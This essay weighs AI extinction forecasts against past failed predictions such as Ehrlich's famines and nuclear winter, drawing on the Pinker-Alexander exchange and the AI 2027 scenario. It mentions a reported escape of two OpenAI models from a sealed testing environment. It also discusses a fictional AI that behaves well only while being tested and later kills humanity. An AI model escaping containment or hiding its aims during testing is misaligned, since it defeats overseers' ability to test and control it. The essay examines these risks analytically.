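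In his recent exchange with Scott Alexander, Pinker attacks the AI scenarios themselves. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) calls most of them "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI exterminates humanity, and remarks that its authors' most likely year was about six weeks away. But 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and the extermination in the scenario happens in mid-2030.

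The political scientist John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) mostly lists predictions about war and leaves out population. A British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau expected a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller adds later fears of Japan, China and terrorism, and agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Warnings can influence that decision. Governments negotiated for decades to limit nuclear weapons partly because they believed the warnings, so Mueller's main example also supports taking warnings seriously.

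Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) covers the widest range of predicted disasters: war, fallout, famine, depletion, pollution and climate. He accepts that each prediction needs judging on its own merits, but complains that forecasters keep jumping from "this could happen in principle" to "this will happen soon". In the 1860s, for example, running out of coal would have shut down industry, but the coal did not run out.

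These lists contain fewer separate cases than they seem to. According to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), Ehrlich fully accepted the forecasts in *The Limits to Growth*. Landau-Taylor names him as a chief organiser of the campaign about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. A critic who counts Ehrlich's population warnings, *The Limits to Growth* and nuclear winter as three failures is partly counting Ehrlich three times. Nuclear winter also can't be counted as a failed forecast, because it describes what would follow a large nuclear war and there hasn't been one.

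### How much a failed forecast shows

Mueller also complains that today's alarmists are harder to prove wrong than Morgenthau was. If people are still here in ten years, those who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can say they were "90 percent right". How much credibility they should lose depends on the chance of disaster they gave. Suppose a reader is undecided between a forecast of disaster and a rival view that the disaster is impossible. If the forecast left a chance s that nothing would happen, and nothing does, the reader's confidence in the forecast should fall from 50 percent to s / (1 + s).

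| Forecast | Chance it gave to the disaster (percent) | Confidence in it if no disaster comes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Famines that are nearly certain, as Ehrlich described them | 95 | 5 |
| Bertrand Russell in 1963, on human extinction before 2000 | 75 | 20 |
| Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, on AI ending normal life within a year | 20 | 44 |
| Hubinger, on AI killing everyone within a decade | 10 | 47 |

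(The 95 is an assumption, since Ehrlich gave no figure. Russell's odds come from the *Reason* article *DONT PAUSE AI RESEARCH*.) Ten quiet years would barely count against Hubinger, so Mueller is right that such forecasts are hard to refute. But a forecaster who thinks the chance is 10 percent has to say so to be honest. Readers can test these forecasters sooner by checking their predictions about the next year or two, as the graders of *AI 2027* did.

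The table shows only how much confidence a reader should lose in the forecast that failed. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) considers a new forecast by the same person. Ehrlich's old mistake is a reason to doubt his new warning, because he may still be relying on the same false premises, but it doesn't prove the warning wrong. Other people's warnings about other subjects should inherit that doubt only to the extent that they rely on the same premises. Ehrlich and the AI forecasters share two premises, that rapid growth will continue and that people will not respond to the danger in time.

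The premise about growth has held up well for AI so far. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) uses the argument from failed forecasts against Pinker. In 2022, language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would fix this. GPT-4 could do such sums. In 2023 he pointed out that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander concludes that AI will keep getting more intelligent and eventually pass humans.

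This criticism is fair, but only about capability. Someone can accept every point about GPT-4 and still doubt that a more intelligent machine would kill anyone.

### Choosing the past cases

A forecaster who estimates the chance of a disaster from past cases has to choose which cases are similar enough to count, known as the reference class. Alexander's fullest reply on this point is a 2024 article on Astral Codex Ten, which responds to an argument that people need not fear AI because they once feared coffee for no reason. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. A reader can learn almost nothing from one false alarm chosen because it was false. To get a useful rule, a critic would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has done this.

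People have at least tried to count alarms, but the two lists described earlier show that the share that proved false depends heavily on who picks the cases. Tobacco and lead show that a lack of alarm is poor evidence of safety, but a government that has received an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right.

The count also depends on how much of a warning has to come true. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War by Landau-Taylor's estimate. Landau-Taylor scores the warning as a failure because civilisation survived, but believing it would have helped a minister in 1932 decide whether to build air-raid shelters.

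Alexander adds that warnings about overpopulation never claimed that everyone would die. A reference class limited to warnings of human extinction would therefore exclude them and consist mostly of warnings about nuclear war and a few exotic accidents.

### Alarms that leave nobody to count them

We can't tell from a record without human extinction whether humanity was safe or lucky, because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose that humanity had faced five dangers in the past century, each with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The survivors would look back on five alarms that had come to nothing, just as they would if the dangers had never been real. The table's figure of 20 percent for Russell is therefore probably too harsh on him.

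Some philosophers disagree, arguing that people should expect to find themselves in a history where the risks were low, since more people live in such histories. Even those who reject this argument can learn from whether disasters that leave survivors have happened. If nuclear war had been as likely as Russell thought, a smaller war that killed millions would probably have happened by now, and people would remember it.

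Famines on the scale Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive to see them, so the fact that they didn't happen is evidence against his model.

Watching for small AI failures seems more useful than counting old population warnings that failed. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed-off testing environment this year. The escape killed no one, but it is better evidence of whether developers can contain their systems than anything Ehrlich wrote.

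### Would people adapt in time?

The population forecasts failed because they assumed people would not respond in time. Farmers planted new seed, and couples had fewer children. If people adapt to AI as well as they did then, the warnings about AI will fail for the same reason, and critics can reasonably ask why this case should be different.

One difference is that AI capabilities are growing much faster than population did. Borlaug's wheat reached Indian fields in quantity 22 years after he began work in Mexico, and during any five of those years the world's population grew by about a tenth. If METR's time horizons kept growing at their recent rate, they would increase 100,000-fold in five years. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would increase about 380-fold. Greater capability does not necessarily mean greater harm, but a government that takes five years to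 write rules for today's AI models will be applying them to very different ones.

AI might also respond to the defences against it, which soil can't do. Wheat rust comes closer, because the fungus evolves to infect resistant wheat and breeders have to keep replacing their varieties, but it doesn't plan ahead. In the passage Pinker quotes from *AI 2027*, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". People normally adapt by seeing a problem and fixing it. If a machine behaves well only while people are testing it, they don't see the problem until it is too late to fix. So far, this is an invented episode in a story.

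The incentives to adapt differ too. Couples who had only the two children they wanted were serving their own interests, and nobody had to organise them. An AI company that slows down loses ground to its rivals, while everybody shares the danger. The risk is therefore more like air pollution than a copper shortage, which rising prices can correct. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, worried in 2017 about an arms race between developers. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. In July 2026, according to Fortune, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for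 "deliberately pacing" development. People are trying to adapt, but the tools they are asking for don't exist yet.

The case that adaptation would work begins with Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is limited because it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Experiments take time and equipment, and other people may notice them. Pessimists Archive similarly argues that a chess program can practise against itself millions of times but can't do the same with the real world. A reader replied under the article that this explains why machines mastered chess first but doesn't show that they can't solve messier problems.

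AI's physical dependence on people is another safeguard. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the exchange, describes Pinker as treating AI's need for chips and electricity made by people as insurance against an apocalypse, and Alexander as expecting people to hand over the power themselves. This safeguard lasts only as long as people control the power stations and chip factories, and whether they keep control depends more on business and politics than on machines.

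Landau-Taylor's best example of successful adaptation is pollution control. Engineers developed chimney scrubbers and lined landfills, and by his account rich countries made such measures compulsory in the 1970s. But this adaptation required laws, and the governments that passed them believed the damage was real.

The record on population and pollution is good reason to expect people to cope with harms from AI that build up visibly, such as fraud or attacks on computer networks. Defenders will also have AI to help them. The record is much weaker evidence that they would cope with a catastrophe that gives no useful warning. So the disagreement between Pinker and Alexander depends largely on whether smaller, visible failures would come first, and early enough for companies and governments to change course. The sandbox escape and the employees' letter that followed it are mildly encouraging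 signs that such failures would come first, but nobody yet knows whether they would come early enough.

### When the forecast is also a plan

Recht also makes a claim that separates AI from population. He argues that the scenarios in *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and investors, so they describe what companies with trillions of dollars intend to build. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes, so nobody should be impressed when they come true.

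A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people act on it. For example, an investor who sees a steep trend in AI progress pays for more chips, researchers use the chips to train a better model, and the trend continues. Landau-Taylor thinks Yudkowsky's warnings worked this way, since they inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Amodei and others to found the laboratories now building the technology he warned about. Some population warnings may instead have been self-defeating, meaning that people acted on them and prevented the predicted outcome.

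Warnings about AI could make people more likely to build a superhuman AI and also make that AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that without the warnings there were a 50 percent chance that somebody builds a superhuman AI, and a 20 percent chance that such an AI causes a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 10 percent. If the warnings attract founders and money, and so raise the chance of building it to 60 percent, they make people safer only if they also lower the chance that it causes a catastrophe to below about 17 percent. Nobody has measured either effect.

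Other critics suspect that warnings about AI are a sales pitch. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry itself has imposed. Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, adds that industry insiders are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because senior scientists sincerely shared Ehrlich's worries too.

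Recht's claim that AI forecasts are plans weakens his comparison with population forecasts. No one was trying to bring about the famines Ehrlich predicted, and parents in the 1960s were not trying to meet population targets. If AI forecasts are targets backed by enormous budgets, the forecasts of capability are more likely to come true than simple extrapolations would be, although companies do miss their targets. Ehrlich's failure would then be a poorer guide to whether those forecasts will come true.

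Recht is less convincing about what the builders want. He writes that they want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". Some of them certainly want to build something more intelligent than people, but a company can plan to do that without intending to kill anyone, and more than a thousand employees have asked for help in going slower. In these forecasts, the catastrophe is an accident that follows from the plan, as an explosion follows from running a boiler at too high a pressure, so calling the plan a design document does not make it less dangerous.

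Recht seems to agree, since he ends his essay by saying that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us". Following Jasanoff, he thinks voters and governments should debate whether to let the companies carry out their plans, and that they can start before anyone has settled the date.
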